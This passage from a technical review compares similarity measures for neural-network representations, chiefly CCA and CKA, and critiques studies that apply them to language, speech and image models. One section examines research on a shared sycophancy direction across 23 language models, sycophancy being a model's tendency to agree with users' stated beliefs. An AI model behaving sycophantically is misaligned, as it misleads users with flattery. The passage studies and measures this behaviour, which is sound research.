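They interpret the decline as greater leakage in more open-ended tasks. Summaries also reuse much of the prompt's wording, which could produce the same order. ρ1 hardly distinguishes the tasks, while the mean clearly separates summarisation from the other two. The shuffled values are close to the theoretical values for Gaussian noise with 25 units and the 200 inputs used in each run, about 0.66 for ρ1. A second embedding model gave similar results in an analysis without whitening, so the pattern does not seem to depend on one set of features.

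## Is CKA a better measure than CCA?

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) in 2019 as a replacement for CCA in comparing networks, and within a few years it had become the usual choice. In the running example, CKA is about 0.0001, although ρ1 is 0.894. Both values are correct because they measure different things. CCA measures how strongly weighted sums of one layer's units correlate with weighted sums of the other's, even if those sums vary very little across inputs. CKA measures whether inputs that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other, and that similarity depends mostly on the directions with the most variance.

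### From similarities between inputs to a score

In a centred representation, the similarity between inputs i and j is the dot product of their rows: the products of their activations on each unit, added together. It is positive when the two inputs differ from the average in the same way, and negative when they differ in opposite ways.

The first layer's similarities form a table K = XXᵀ, with one row and one column per input, and the second layer's form a table L = YYᵀ. The tables have the same size however wide the layers are, and each cell refers to the same pair of inputs in both, so we can compare them cell by cell without matching any units. Linear CKA multiplies corresponding cells, adds up the products and divides out the overall scale:

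CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

If we write each table as one long list of numbers, this is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and it runs from 0 to 1. Statisticians have called it the RV coefficient since 1976.

We can also compute it from covariances. Each Kᵢⱼ is a sum over the units of X, and each Lᵢⱼ is a sum over the units of Y. Multiplying these out and regrouping the terms turns the sum over pairs of inputs into a sum over pairs of units:

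Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ (Σᵢ xᵢₖ yᵢₗ)²

The bracket on the right is n − 1 times the covariance of unit k in the first layer with unit l in the second. If ‖C‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix C, then

CKA = ‖Cxy‖² / (‖Cxx‖ · ‖Cyy‖)

In the running example, the numerator is 1. The loud units' variances dominate the denominator, which is about 100 × 100, so CKA is about 0.0001. In the first layer's table of similarities, the entry for inputs i and j is 100aᵢaⱼ + sᵢsⱼ. CKA is so low because the first term, which is typically a hundred times larger than the second, has no counterpart in the other layer.

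CKA can also use a kernel in place of the dot product, but Kornblith and colleagues found that a Gaussian kernel gave similar results in most of their experiments. Most later work uses the linear version.

### How does the formula differ from CCA's?

The difference is clearest when we write both measures in terms of principal components. Let rᵢⱼ be the correlation between component i of the first layer and component j of the second, λᵢ and μⱼ the variances of those components, and p the number of units in the narrower layer.

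Mean squared CCA = Σ rᵢⱼ² / p

Linear CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼrᵢⱼ² / √(Σλᵢ² · Σμⱼ²)

CCA weights every pair of components equally, whereas CKA multiplies each squared correlation by the variances of both components. In the running example, the only correlated pair has r² = 0.8. CCA divides this by two, giving 0.4. CKA multiplies it by the variances, 1 and 1.25, then divides by about 10,000, giving about 0.0001.

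The next table compares the first layer, (10a, s), with four possible second layers. As before, t is a signal unrelated to s.

| Second layer | ρ1 | Mean squared CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10b, s + e), shares only the quiet signal | 0.894 | 0.40 | 0.0001 |
| (10a, t), shares only the loud signal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.9999 |
| (10a, 10a + s), same information, mixed | 1 | 1 | 0.998 |
| (a, 10s), same information, volumes swapped | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

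In the second row, the layers share only one of their two signals, yet their CKA is nearly 1. In the last row, each layer is an exact linear transformation of the other, but their CKA is only 0.02. Rotating a layer or multiplying all its units by the same number doesn't change CKA, but rescaling individual units can.

Kornblith and colleagues defend weighting directions by variance with evidence that high-variance directions are consistent across networks. When they plotted CIFAR-10 test images on the first two principal components of a layer, the plots looked similar for two separately trained networks. They also note that distances between activations, which depend mainly on these components, are useful in practice, for example in transferring style between images. This is good evidence that high-variance directions matter, but it doesn't show that low-variance ones are unimportant.

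CCA and CKA are the ends of a continuous range set by the ridge penalty κ, described earlier as a remedy for chance correlations. Raising κ reduces the influence of low-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues show that the sum of squared ridge correlations, once normalised, equals mean squared CCA at κ = 0 and approaches linear CKA as κ grows. In the running example, this score is 0.40 at κ = 0, 0.18 at 1, 0.01 at 10 and 0.0004 at 100.

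Linear CKA can also never exceed ρ1². For given variances, its numerator is largest when the components match one to one, in order of variance, with perfect correlation, and even then it is no larger than the denominator. If no correlation exceeds ρ1, the numerator is at most ρ1² times the denominator. In the running example, CKA almost reaches this limit of 0.80 when the shared signal is the one with high variance. A high CKA therefore guarantees a high first canonical correlation, but CKA can be low even when ρ1 is high.

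*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a similar one-way relation for regression. A linear CKA close to 1 implies that ridge regression can predict one layer well from the other, but good prediction doesn't imply a high CKA. In the last row of the table, for example, each layer predicts the other perfectly even though their CKA isn't high.

### The layer-matching test

The result that did most to establish CKA came from a simple test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, each from different random weights. For every layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in each of the others and counted how often it was at the same depth. They excluded the output layer, which left nine layers, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

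| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| SVCCA (mean) | 9.9% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

CKA was almost perfect, and none of the CCA measures in the table did better than guessing. Chance correlation probably explains part of CCA's poor result. If each grid position counts as a unit, these networks narrow from 16,384 units near the input to 64 before the output. With 50,000 training images, the mean squared correlation expected by chance between a narrow late layer and one of the first layers is 0.33, compared with 0.08 for two layers with 4,096 units each. Chance therefore favors the early layers as matches for almost any layer, whatever the networks have learned.

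A second experiment supports this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens. All 12 sublayers had the same width, so none was more likely than another to be matched by chance. This time every measure did far better than the 8% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied with which of four points in each sublayer the activations were recorded at: 85–95% for mean CCA, 76–90% for SVCCA, 87–96% for PWCCA and 74–96% for linear CKA. Mean CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points.

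The 2019 result is therefore best read as evidence about wide convolutional layers of unequal size. It doesn't show that CCA fails on language models, where layers usually have the same width and inputs are plentiful.

Layer matching is also a doubtful criterion. The test is valid only if layers at the same depth in two networks are more alike than layers at different depths, which is plausible but unproven. A measure could pass without detecting any shared content. For example, if the average size of the activations rose steadily with depth in all ten networks, comparing that one number would match the layers perfectly. The test also treats every difference between two training runs as noise, although such differences can affect behaviour.

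Kornblith and colleagues had other evidence that CKA tracks something useful. They made a network deeper by repeating its layers. Accuracy rose from 93.9% with 10 layers to 94.8% with 18, then fell to 91.3% with 66. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one by CKA. Simple classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy had stopped improving before the halfway point.

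### Dominant directions and outlying inputs

CKA's weighting can hide the loss of important information. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they measured how well a linear classifier could still recover a sentence's sentiment. Their threshold for a noticeable change was the typical distance between BERT models trained from different random weights.

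CKA did not cross its threshold until 97% of the components were deleted, leaving about 23 of 768. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. PWCCA crossed its threshold when about 55% of the components were deleted and accuracy was still 75%.

Unusual inputs can have the opposite effect and make CKA too low. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a representation and a copy of it in which a single input has moved far away. Let D be the layer's effective number of dimensions, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which is 1 if a single direction holds all the variance. If the moved input started at a typical distance from the centre, then as it moves further and further away,

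CKA → √D / (n − 1)

For 10,000 inputs and D = 25, this is 0.0005, even though 9,999 of the inputs have not moved. The moved input dominates the table of similarities for the representation in which it moved, so the score depends almost entirely on how prominent that input is in the other table.

A single input must move a very long way to have this effect. If we compare (10a, s) with a copy of itself on 10,000 inputs, we have to move one input along the quiet axis by about 130 times the loud unit's standard deviation to halve CKA. With 100 inputs, 13 times is enough. Smaller shifts are enough when many inputs move together. In one of Davari and colleagues' simulations, the data formed two clusters of 10,000 points each, and pushing the clusters apart lowered CKA from 1 to below 0.2. They also moved whole classes of images within the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, in directions that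 did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell almost to zero, but the same linear classifier labelled over 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move.

CCA is much less sensitive to this kind of change. Shifting any group of inputs in one direction doesn't change weighted sums of the units whose weights are orthogonal to that direction, so for a layer of 100 units, at least 99 of the canonical correlations between the original and the shifted copy stay at exactly 1.

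Such shifts also arise without deliberate intervention. In work that Davari and colleagues cite, Nguyen and colleagues found that CKA shows large blocks of apparently similar layers in very wide and very deep networks, and traced the blocks to a few dominant inputs. It is therefore worth recomputing CKA without the inputs that have the largest activations to see whether the score changes.

### Changing CKA without changing behaviour

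Davari and colleagues also tried to change CKA on purpose. They took a trained CIFAR-10 network and trained it further to keep its outputs the same while bringing the CKA scores between its layers close to a chosen pattern. The original network was 85.9% accurate. Its accuracy was 85.5% after they made all the layers similar to one another, and 85.4% after they made them all dissimilar. They also produced patterns of scores shaped like a Christmas tree and a carrot, with accuracies of 85.5% and 85.7%.

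In a plot of the last hidden layer of the network with artificially similar layers, a group of inputs from one class had moved far away from the rest. The optimisation had produced the kind of shift that the theory describes, although it was not set up to do so.

These networks are contrived, since ordinary training does not optimize for a particular CKA pattern. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit the measure or the work that uses it. Still, the experiment rules out the common inference that a change in the CKA pattern means a change in what the network can do.

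### Does CKA need fewer inputs?

Like CCA, CKA is positive for two unrelated layers in any finite sample. This happens because each diagonal entry of a similarity table is an input's similarity to itself, which is a sum of squares and so is positive in both tables. The products of these entries add up, while the products off the diagonal vary in sign and tend to cancel.

For independent Gaussian layers that both have effective dimension D, the chance value of CKA on n inputs is about D/(n + D). If all 100 units of each layer have equal variance and are uncorrelated, D is 100, and on 1,000 inputs CKA is about 0.09, hardly better than the 0.10 for mean squared CCA. CKA has a clearer advantage when a few directions hold most of the variance. For two layers of 4,096 units with an effective dimension of 50, chance CKA on 10,000 inputs would be 0.005, whereas mean squared CCA would still be 0.41.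 CKA does approach 1 as D becomes much larger than n, but it has no sharp limit like the one beyond which every CCA score is 1.

Even a small chance value can exceed the true CKA when the true CKA is also small. In the running example, D is about 1, so chance alone gives a CKA of about 0.01 on 100 inputs, a hundred times the true score. Even on 10,000 inputs, chance contributes as much as the real shared signal.

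The usual correction leaves out the diagonal and adjusts for the centring. Gröger and colleagues explain that a value near zero on this unbiased version means no more agreement than chance would produce. Their shuffling method, described earlier, serves the same purpose for any measure. The correction doesn't always change the conclusions. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) relates the similarity of language models to how they behave together, and reports consistent trends with ordinary and unbiased CKA. The unbiased version takes almost no extra computation, so there is little reason not to use it.

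### Which measure tracks behaviour best?

Ding and colleagues tested the measures against differences in behaviour rather than intuitions about which layers ought to be similar. They collected sets of representations from networks that varied in some respect, such as their random starting weights, and chose the most accurate representation in each set as a reference. They then calculated how far every other representation was from the reference and how much the two differed in accuracy on some task. A good measure should give larger distances where the accuracies differ more, so they scored each measure by the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

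Besides CKA and PWCCA, they tested the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the squared distance that remains after the best rotation. If both representations have a total squared length of 1, the distance is 2 − 2S, where

S = (sum of the singular values of Cxy) / √(total variance of X × total variance of Y)

Procrustes also favours high-variance directions, but less strongly than CKA, which adds up the squares of the same singular values and so is dominated more by the largest ones. In the running example, the Procrustes similarity S is 0.01 and CKA is 0.0001. For (10a, s) and (a, 10s), S is 0.20 and CKA is 0.02.

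The rank correlations for language models were as follows.

| What varied | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and depth | Classifier for question–answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Starting weights and depth | Classifier for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | Classifier for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
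| Fine-tuning run | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning runs | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning runs | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA did best when the layers differed in depth, as in the layer-matching test. PWCCA did best when the researchers deleted components or varied only the fine-tuning. Procrustes was never last and had the highest average, 0.58, but CKA and PWCCA were close at 0.56 and 0.54. Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes as a consistent choice. These averages only weakly support that recommendation, since a different mix of tasks could easily reverse the order.

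The 100 fine-tuned models started from the same pre-trained network and did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA, computed on the ordinary sentences alone, partly tracked this variation. Sensitivity to differences between training runs counts against a measure in the layer-matching test, but here it reflected a real difference in behaviour.

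For image networks, CKA and Procrustes scored about the same. PWCCA could not be used because the layers had more units than there were images.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison so far, covering 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests relate similarity to differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others check whether a measure can separate groups of networks trained differently, for example on correct and random labels. These five tests all compare the last hidden layer. The sixth checks whether similarity falls with the distance between layers.

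Across all tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes always ranked in the top half. SVCCA did not stand out, and Klabunde and colleagues conclude that CCA-based measures did worse overall than those that align representations, compare similarity tables or compare neighbours. Jaccard similarity, another measure of shared nearest neighbours, ranked first overall for images.

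The detailed scores are less orderly than the rankings. In each cell of the next table, the first number is for BERT on sentiment and the second is for the image network ResNet-18. Higher is better in every row. The first two rows and the last are rank correlations, and the others measure how well similarity separates the groups.

| Test | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.33, −0.02 | −0.08, 0.29 | −0.06, 0.36 | −0.14, 0.21 |
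| Difference in predictions | −0.32, 0.13 | 0.47, 0.21 | 0.48, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.24 |
| Random labels | 0.27, 0.81 | 0.64, 1.00 | 0.59, 1.00 | 0.49, 0.72 |
| Shortcuts in the data | 0.32, 0.99 | 0.36, 0.55 | 0.38, 1.00 | 0.43, 1.00 |
| Altered training inputs | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.61, 0.40 | 0.61, 0.90 | 0.52, 0.71 |
| Order of layers | 1.00, 0.11 | 0.64, 0.20 | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.99, 0.55 |

PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly but did not distinguish BERT models trained on correct labels from those trained on random ones. Its score of 0.27 is about what guessing would give with three groups of five models. CKA's results are the most consistent of the four measures here, which fits with its ranking first for language. But none of the four predicted differences in accuracy between BERT models, and even for the image network the highest correlation was 0.36. Each of these two tests compares only ten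 networks, so small differences between measures mean little.

In speech, the choice of measure seems to matter less. In their vowel study, Khaous and Wisniewski used CKA, Procrustes and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates tables of distances between inputs. They expressed the advantage of pre-trained models as a share of the range between an untrained network and a perfect match, and it was then of the same order of magnitude on all three measures. The range itself was 0.50 for RSA but 0.33 and 0.17 for the other two, so raw differences aren't comparable across measures. CCA would have been useless for this comparison, because each row was a vowel category and no language had more than 28, far fewer than the units in a typical layer.

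### When similarity and function come apart

The weak correlations with behaviour may not be due to flaws in the measures, which compare hidden layers and ignore output weights. Suppose two networks both output s. One has the hidden layer (10a, s) and the other has (10b, s), and both give the first unit a weight of zero. Their outputs are identical, but their hidden layers have a CKA of 0.0001 and a mean squared CCA of 0.5. If instead both networks have the hidden layer (10a, s), but one outputs a and the other outputs s, every similarity measure gives the hidden layers a perfect score even though the outputs are unrelated.

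*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how far this freedom extends in networks with two linear layers. As described earlier, any invertible matrix can mix the hidden units, as long as the next layer undoes the mixing. CCA ignores this change, whereas CKA ignores it only if the matrix is a rotation or a uniform rescaling. The hidden layer can also carry information irrelevant to the task, provided that the second layer ignores it or cancels it out, and this affects both measures.

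In simulations, Braun and colleagues randomly varied networks' weights while keeping the error at its minimum. They used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. The accuracy depended mainly on whether the networks carried irrelevant information, and much less on whether they computed the same function. The similarity tables of networks that carried such information also varied unpredictably, so RSA scores rose and fell while the outputs stayed the same. CKA should have the same problem because it uses the same kind of table.

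They also looked for conditions that would make networks computing the same function have similar representations. Robustness to noise in the weights does this, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. If a network has the hidden layer (10a, s) and outputs s, random noise of variance σ² in each output weight adds 101σ² to the mean squared error, of which 100σ² comes from the unused unit, 10a. A robust network would therefore keep that unit's activity small. Braun and colleagues prove that the linear networks most robust to weight noise all have the same table of similarities for a given task, so their CKA with one another would be 1.

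This is probably the best theoretical argument for CKA. If training favours small weights and activations, the network will tend to use the high-variance directions, so weighting by variance makes sense. Many training methods do favour small weights and activations, but how strongly they do so in large networks is an open question. The freedom also exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted labels for the training set.

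Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that if two representations contain exactly the same information about the input, they contain the same information about every task that depends only on the input. But two networks can share all the information relevant to a task and still differ in what they retain about the input, because they can discard different irrelevant details.

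The guarantee requires exact equality, however, so a high CKA is not enough. For example, the layers (10a, s) and (10a, t) have a CKA of 0.9999, but only the first is useful for a task that depends on s.

A more direct way to test whether two layers support the same behaviour is to connect them. In model stitching, researchers feed one network's layer into the later layers of another through a small trained map and measure the combined network's accuracy. Almudévar and Ortega show that stitching has to succeed in both directions, because a layer with extra information can replace one with less, but not the reverse. The result also depends on how powerful the map is. With a linear map, (10a, s) and (a, 10s) would be interchangeable, as CCA indicates, despite their CKA of 0.02.

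## What has CCA shown about language and speech models?

Soon after the SVCCA paper appeared, researchers began using CCA to find out when and where language models pick up different kinds of information. In 2019, Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez compared a recurrent language model at successive points in its training with separate networks that labelled words by part of speech, meaning or topic. The SVCCA scores indicated that the language model learned parts of speech earlier than topics. In the same year, Elena Voita, Rico Sennrich and Ivan Titov combined CCA with estimates of mutual information to follow how the representations of words change through the layers of transformers. In models trained to predict the next word, the higher layers gradually lost information about the past and built up a prediction. In models trained to fill in hidden words, a word's representation first gained information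 about its context and lost some about the word's identity, then recovered that identity near the top layers.

Both studies based their conclusions on the shape of a curve across layers or training steps, which makes those conclusions fairly robust to chance agreement. If every layer has the same width and receives the same inputs, chance agreement raises the whole curve by about the same amount. This is unlikely to create a peak, but it makes the curve's height much less reliable than its shape.

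### Comparing speech models with known properties

Speech foundation models, such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, are large networks that developers train on recorded speech and then adapt to many tasks. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) uses CCA to compare each layer of these models with properties that researchers already understand. To test for phones, the sounds that make up speech, it compares the layer with a matrix that has one column per phone and a 1 in the column of the phone being spoken. Other comparisons use the sound's spectrum, or the word's identity, pronunciation, part of speech or meaning.

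A 2021 study by Pasad, Chou and Livescu found that the representations in wav2vec 2.0 become less similar to the acoustic input through the layers, then more similar again near the top. Information about phones and words is strongest in the layers between. A comparison with labels is easier to interpret than one between two networks, because we know in advance what any shared direction encodes.

Chance agreement still affects comparisons between models of different sizes. The smaller versions of these models have 768 units per layer, while a larger version has 1,024. With 7,680 word segments, for example, the mean squared correlation expected by chance would be 0.10 at every layer of the smaller versions and 0.13 at every layer of the larger one. Which layer scores highest within a model is therefore better evidence than a small difference in scores between two models.

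Pasad also applies CKA, Procrustes distance, mutual information and linear classifiers to the same layers, and compares the scores with performance on tasks such as speech recognition. Pasad reports that the layer-by-layer findings have practical implications for those tasks. Comparing the scores with task performance is a useful check, since a layer rich in phonetic information ought to help a speech recogniser, but it doesn't show that the original model uses the information at that layer.

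### Do multilingual models share one space?

In 2019, Singh and colleagues used CCA to compare how multilingual BERT, a language model trained on text in 104 languages, represents equivalent sentences in different languages. They concluded that the model separates languages instead of using a common space. Other researchers, using other methods, concluded that much of the space is shared. Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models*, note that the choice of similarity measure can affect the conclusion.

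Their own test transfers pruned networks between languages instead of measuring the similarity of activations. They trained the model on a task in one language, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their original values, and repeated this until half the weights were gone. They then trained the remaining network on the same task in another language. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the networks found for English and French worked about as well in every other language tested as those languages' own networks did. When the task was to predict hidden words, none of the transferred networks fully matched the network found for the target language.

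These results suggest that the languages share many of the model's weights, but that some tasks also need language-specific weights. A low CCA score between languages is compatible with this, because the same weights could be useful in both languages even if few weighted sums of activations agree across translations.

### Matching sparse-autoencoder features

Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, asked whether different models learn the same features. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model and paired features whose activations correlated strongly on the same text. They used SVCCA to compare the two sets of dictionary vectors and found significant similarity between models.

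The rows of the two matrices here are features instead of inputs, so the sample size is the number of matched pairs. A high score means the paired features have a similar arrangement in the two models. It doesn't cover features without a good partner, so it can't show that two models have mostly the same features. The share of features with a good partner would be at least as informative as the SVCCA score.

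### Four applications from 2026

Recent studies use CCA for a wider range of purposes. Wang and colleagues look for a representation of sycophancy that 23 language models share, and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* examines how a picture changes a model's representation of a word. In *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026) use CCA to choose features on which two image encoders agree. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) relate similarities between the parts of a language model to its reasoning performance.

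| Study | What it compares | Inputs | Dimensions per side | Score | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Selected units in two language models | 6,678 examples | 2–38 | ρ1 and mean correlation | Random units |
| *Real Images, Worse Judgments* | Words with and without a picture, in one model | About 2,100 words | 10 | All ten correlations | Blank and noise pictures |
| Lewis and colleagues | Two image encoders | About 128,000 images | 192–1,024 | Accuracy of a classifier | PCA |
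| Huang and colleagues | Two attention heads in one model | 400 questions | Up to 128 | Transformed sum of correlations | None for the similarities |

For independent Gaussian inputs, chance alone would give a ρ1 of at most 0.18 in the first three studies, so having too few inputs is not their main problem. In the fourth study, chance alone could give a ρ1 as high as 0.93.

### Do 23 models share a sycophancy direction?

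Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated belief or preference. For each of the 23 models, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to separate sycophantic from other examples using the activations of individual units. They kept the units with positive weights, between 42 and 101 per model, after training had set most of the weights to zero. They then reduced these units' activations to the principal components that hold 90% of the variance and ran CCA between every pair of models.

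They did this once with raw activations and once with a measure of how much each unit contributes to its layer's output. This measure multiplies the size of the activation by the length of the unit's outgoing weights and divides by the length of the layer's output. As a control, they repeated the analysis with the same number of randomly chosen units. These are the averages over all pairs of models.

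| | Activations: selected units | Activations: random units | Contributions: selected units | Contributions: random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ1 | 0.938 | 0.667 | 0.974 | 0.817 |
| Mean correlation | 0.515 | 0.222 | 0.648 | 0.233 |

The random-unit values of ρ1 come from the paper's appendix. A table in the main text gives them as 0.367 and 0.317, but these are probably misprints, since the appendix repeats the higher values and its argument depends on them.

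Wang and colleagues conclude that a single canonical correlation is not decisive evidence, because random units can also produce a high one. This caution is right, but the numbers don't support their explanation that CCA can find such correlations by chance in finite samples. With 6,678 independent examples, chance would give a ρ1 of only 0.24, even with 101 components on each side. Chance could produce a ρ1 of 0.667 only if the examples overlapped so much that they were equivalent to fewer than about 800 independent ones.

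Most of the agreement between random units is therefore probably real, and may come from simple properties of the text such as its length or format. Random units are a good control for this agreement, unlike a shuffled baseline.

They rely instead on the mean correlation, which more than doubles when they use the selected units. But the control uses the same number of random units without fixing the number of components that remain after PCA. Suppose two models share only three directions, with correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.48 if each model keeps four components and 0.16 if each keeps twelve. If random units need more components to reach 90% of the variance, their mean will be lower even when they share just as much. Comparing the sums of the squared correlations, or fixing the number of components, would avoid this.

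**Selection by label.** A more basic problem is that the classifiers selected units in every model based on how well they tracked the same labels. If a weighted sum of units in each of two models correlates with the label at 0.95, those sums must correlate with each other at 0.80 or more. A high ρ1 was therefore almost guaranteed once the classifiers worked well. The result does show that all these models carry linear information about which examples are sycophantic. To test whether they share anything more specific, one could regress the label out of both sets of components and run CCA again.

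The mean correlation may not mainly reflect sycophancy either. For activations, the first principal component of the selected units has an average cosine of only 0.06 with the classifier's direction. Two random directions among 66 units, the average number selected, would typically have a cosine of about 0.10, so much of what the models share in these components may concern other properties of the text. For contributions, the average cosine is 0.46, which makes a stronger case that the correlation reflects sycophancy.

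Wang and colleagues also intervened on the models, mostly to test repetition (getting stuck in a loop). They amplified or suppressed the part of each model's activations that lies in its own repetition components. Going from the strongest suppression to the strongest amplification raised the repetition rate in all 23 models, by 0.119 on average. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, it rose from 0.322 to 0.840. This is good evidence that the components affect behaviour within each model, but the interventions did not use the canonical directions. A direct test of a shared sycophancy direction would be to use CCA to map a direction from one model into another and check whether it changes the second model's sycophancy.

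### Does fine-tuning rewrite the representation?

Wang and colleagues draw their main conclusion from a related calculation within a single model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of each behaviour, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer one response over another. They measured the principal angles between the components before and after training, and averaged the squared cosines to get an overlap, which is 1 if the subspace has not moved.

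The average overlap was 0.94 after DPO and 0.75 after SFT. They conclude that SFT tends to change the geometry behind a behaviour, while DPO mainly changes how strongly the model uses that geometry.

The behaviour scores suggest a simpler explanation, that DPO changed very little. After SFT, the paper's two sycophancy scores were 0.886 and 0.646 for the run meant to increase sycophancy, and 0.442 and 0.330 for the run meant to reduce it. After DPO, they were 0.370 and 0.474 for the first aim, and 0.342 and 0.436 for the second. A method that barely changes a behaviour would probably leave the model's representation of it mostly intact. Comparing SFT and DPO runs that changed the behaviour by the same amount would separate the two explanations.

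SFT also preserved most of the original model's sycophancy subspace, so "rewrite" seems too strong a word for what it did. The overlap was 0.77 in one direction and 0.80 in the other. The original subspace has 8 dimensions among 92 units, and two random subspaces of that size would have an overlap of only 0.09.

### How does a picture change a word's representation?

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* asked vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, to rate how concrete a word is or how easily it brings an image to mind. It used CCA to compare Qwen2.5-VL's final-layer representations of the same words without a picture and with a blank picture, random noise or a photograph retrieved for the word.

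All ten canonical correlations remained high with blank and noise pictures but were much lower with photographs, where the last few were close to zero. Chance would give a ρ1 of about 0.14 here, which is too low to explain the high correlations and can only have inflated the low ones.

The drop has at least two possible explanations. The photograph may replace or distort the model's information about the word. It may instead add a large amount of new variation, which fills the ten highest-variance components and leaves information about the word out of the comparison. In the running example, keeping one component per layer hid the shared signal s in the same way. Repeating the analysis with 10, 50 and 200 components would help distinguish the two explanations.

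The blank picture is also a weak control for this purpose because it is the same for every word, while the photographs differ. If the blank picture shifts every representation by the same amount, centring removes its effect. The study had a suitable control, in which each word came with a photograph retrieved for a different word, but used it only for the models' ratings, not for CCA. It is therefore unclear whether the correlations fell because the photographs matched the words or simply because the photographs varied.

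Other evidence supports the broader conclusion that photographs interfere with these judgements. Linear regression predicted the human ratings less accurately from Qwen2.5-VL's internal representations when the prompt included a photograph. The model's typical error on the five-point concreteness scale rose from 0.77 without a picture to 1.07 with an ImageNet photograph for abstract words, but fell from 1.14 to 0.82 for concrete words. Fifty people who rated how easily words evoke an image also gave higher ratings when they saw photographs, but their accuracy fell much less than the models' did.

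Telling the model that the picture might be irrelevant reduced some of the errors, especially for words that are hard to picture. Because this intervention changes the prompt, it doesn't show which internal directions cause the errors. The CCA result suggests that photographs change the model's dominant directions, but the evidence of harm comes from the regressions and ratings.

### Agreement or whitening?

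Lewis and colleagues use canonical directions to build new features. They run CCA on the outputs of two image encoders for the same images, then train a linear classifier on the resulting variates. They argue that features shared by two separately trained encoders are more likely to be useful. On ImageNet, the method often improved accuracy, even when it kept fewer dimensions.

Some of the gains can't come from agreement between the two encoders. CCA discards nothing from the narrower encoder's outputs and only whitens and rotates them. The second encoder determines only the rotation, which a linear classifier can undo, so the second encoder adds no information.

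The smallest encoder's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 44.7% when its partner was the next size up, and to 44.8% with either of two much larger partners. If the encoder had gained knowledge from its partner, the choice of partner would probably have mattered more. Whitening is a more plausible cause, because gradient descent usually trains a linear classifier faster when all its inputs have the same variance.

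Lewis and colleagues also paired encoders of equal size, only one of which had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. The encoder without fine-tuning improved by up to 12.6 percentage points, which they interpret as a transfer of what its partner learned during fine-tuning. But both encoders keep all their dimensions in this experiment, so the same objection applies. A simple test would be to whiten each encoder without a partner.

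The method does select features when the second encoder is narrower. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for the base-size and large encoders. With the original features, accuracy was 68.6% for the base-size encoder and 79.6% for the large one.

| Dimensions kept | Base, PCA | Base, CCA | Large, PCA | Large, CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (all, for the large encoder) | – | – | – | 81.2% |
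| 768 (all, for the base encoder) | – | 74.7% | 79.8% | 80.9% |
| 384 | 68.4% | 73.1% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| 192 | 65.8% | 69.9% | 78.1% | 76.3% |

The base encoder loses only 1.6 points relative to its own whitened features when CCA halves its dimensions, so the shared directions retain most of the useful information. It is less clear whether they are better than the high-variance directions that PCA keeps, because only the CCA features were whitened. Even with the advantage of whitening, CCA did slightly worse than PCA for the large encoder at 384 dimensions and clearly worse at 192.

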